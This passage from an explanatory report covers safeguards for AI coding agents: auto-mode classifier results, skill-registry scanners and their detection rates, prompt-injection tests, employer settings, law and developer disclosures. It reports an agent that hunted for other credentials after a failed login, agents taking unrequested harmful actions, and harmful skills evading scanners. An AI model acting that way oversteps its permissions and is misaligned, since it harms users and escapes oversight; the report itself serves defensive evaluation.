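In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

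Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but they support the fairly modest conclusion that auto mode is probably safer than skipping prompts or approving them by habit. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be less safe for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

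Giving an agent a separate account, such as a mailbox that receives only a bakery's orders, limits what the agent can reach without anyone having to judge its commands. This works only if the agent can't find the owner's password. Anthropic describes an agent that began searching the computer for other credentials after a login failed.

### What OpenClaw's maintainers changed

A harness's developers choose its default settings, which most people will keep. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to make OpenClaw both convenient and safe enough by default. When the maintainers tightened the limits on where the agent could work, users complained, but looser limits could lead to security incidents.

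The maintainers also cut the amount of outside code that OpenClaw depends on and got to know the people who maintain the rest. They ask contributors for screenshots, tests and transcripts of their conversations with agents, which help reviewers see whether the contributor understood the change. OpenClaw joined the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which provides money and security training. One participant said it had taught him what to ask agents to check.

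These changes are sensible, but GitHub gives no figures for their effect. Akhond and colleagues found that 137 of the 180 security issues they studied on GitHub had been closed. This is weak evidence that the problems were fixed, because maintainers also close duplicates and reports they disagree with.

### Screening skills

Researchers have measured skill screening on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, much more thoroughly. In February 2026 OpenClaw began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs and can also have a model analyse the code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned at the time that this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful skill may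 contain only ordinary sentences.

By the end of May, ClawHub was combining VirusTotal with two other scanners. One checks code and text for suspicious patterns, and the other, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, checks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. A language model then classifies each skill based on the scanners' results. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills, of which this process had classed 206 as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had been flagged by only one of the three scanners. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, attribute this to the scanners looking for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%.

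Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested the scanners in *After the Party* by having two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanner that uses a language model had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, compared with 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for the pattern-based scanner. The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. A concern didn't necessarily mean that a skill was malicious. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers had, so the rates for the whole registry could differ.

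Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. ClawHub's own pattern-based scanner caught 7.4% of the malicious skills and raised no false alarms. ClawHub also uses SkillSpector and a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, so 7.4% isn't its overall detection rate. When run with a language model, those two scanners caught between 69% and 94% of the malicious skills, depending on the model. The best overall result came from skill-vetter, which no registry in the study used. It caught 93% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

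Even a scanner this good would produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills were rare. Suppose 1% of 65,000 skills are malicious:

- **Malicious skills flagged:** 650 × 93% ≈ 605
- **Harmless skills flagged:** 64,350 × 6.3% ≈ 4,054

Only 13% of the flagged skills would be malicious. If a registry blocked every flagged skill, it would remove thousands of useful ones, but if it only added warnings, users would learn to ignore the warnings. Among the ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector reports, 45.8% already carry a recommendation not to install.

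Scanning all 65,000 skills would cost about $75 in computing, at the price Yang and colleagues estimate for skill-vetter with a small open-weight model. Most of the expense would come from having people check more than 4,600 warnings. These reviewers would get little help from other users, since Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments.

Many false alarms come from skills that need a password or key to work. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because the skill sent an access key to the company that had issued the key. In some attacks that scanners missed, a model had found the harmful instruction but rated it as minor or dismissed it in a later check.

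Reviewers can't fully predict what an agent will do with a skill by reading it beforehand. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), an agent ran 144 commands while following 39 skills, and only two of them appeared word for word in the skills' instructions. This is a reason to check actions as they happen, as Codex's Guardian and Claude Code's auto mode do.

A registry's screening also protects only that registry. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already had security checks. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on two other registries, one of which, SkillsMP, lists more than four million skill files.

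### Providers and employers

A company that hosts a model can refuse harmful requests and close accounts whichever harness a customer uses, but it can't do this when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggests that the model can matter more than the checks around it. The test used 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. With permission checks turned off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code, compared with 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Codex's automatic reviewer cut the 19% to 5.8%, while no attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results were published, so the gap may have changed.

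In auto mode, Anthropic's servers also scan web pages, files and other tool results. If something looks like an injected instruction, the servers add a warning before the text reaches the model. The user can't edit this check but can leave auto mode.

An employer can take some of these choices away from staff. Claude Code's managed settings let administrators fix the default mode, turn auto mode off and list actions it must never approve. Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose company considered it too dangerous to let staff skip permissions entirely. He had built a prototype that sent sensitive requests to a colleague over Slack, but dropped it when auto mode came out.

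Managed settings cover only the harness they were written for, so an employee who can install software could use a different harness. An employer can ban agents and prevent people from installing them on work computers, but it has less control over a personal laptop.

Recognising agents by their web traffic is also unreliable. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of 30 prominent agents published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to identify them, and six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. A company could block connections to the main model providers, but this wouldn't stop a model running on an employee's own machine.

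### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption doesn't cover practices the Act bans, high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, or systems subject to the Act's transparency rules. A company that sells a customer-service agent built on OpenClaw must therefore make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

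The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and this transparency duty in August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses were also due then, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for most such uses.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It covers open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a harness and earns nothing from it has no duties under the Act. But under its preamble, a free program counts as commercial if the maker uses it to earn money from other services. Codex seems to fit this description, so OpenAI probably has a manufacturer's duties even though Codex has an Apache licence.

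Organisations that support open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined for breaking these rules. The OpenClaw Foundation may be one of them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

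In the United States, the standards agency NIST has worked on voluntary guidance. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing agents. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may access. None of this requires developers to add a sandbox or users to turn one on.

Chinese authorities both encouraged OpenClaw and tried to limit it. The industry ministry warned in February 2026 that badly configured installations could expose users to attacks and data leaks. In March, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed subsidies for businesses building on OpenClaw, while state agencies and banks were warned not to install it on office computers. These policies can coexist, since a government can want companies to develop a tool and still keep it away from sensitive records.

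### What developers disclose

Buyers and regulators can judge an agent's safeguards only if they know what the safeguards are and whether anyone has tested them. For the *2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues looked for this information on 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, act through tools and cope with loosely worded tasks. It also had to be publicly available, easy to set up and useful for general work.

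The agent or its developer also had to be prominent. An agent met this requirement if it had at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined certain AI safety or transparency efforts. The final list had 12 chat-based agents, five that operate a browser or device and 13 for business processes. Seven of these had an open-source framework or harness, including Codex and Gemini CLI.

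The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents, or 240 entries in all, and found nothing public for 135. For 25 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Nine agents had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. Four had no documented way for a user to stop them.

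Developers of open-source agents didn't always disclose more than developers of closed ones. Claude Code, a closed harness, was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Readers can learn from public code how a permission check works, but not how often the whole agent fails.

The index is based on what developers have published, not on tests of the agents, so a blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. The researchers gave all 30 companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four replied with substantive comments.

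The index covers widely used products, so it also leaves out many agents that matter for safety. OpenClaw isn't in it because, at the cut-off on 31 December 2025, it was about a month old and not yet popular. The rules also excluded agents that companies use only internally, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, and specialised tools, which would include a harness built only for hacking.
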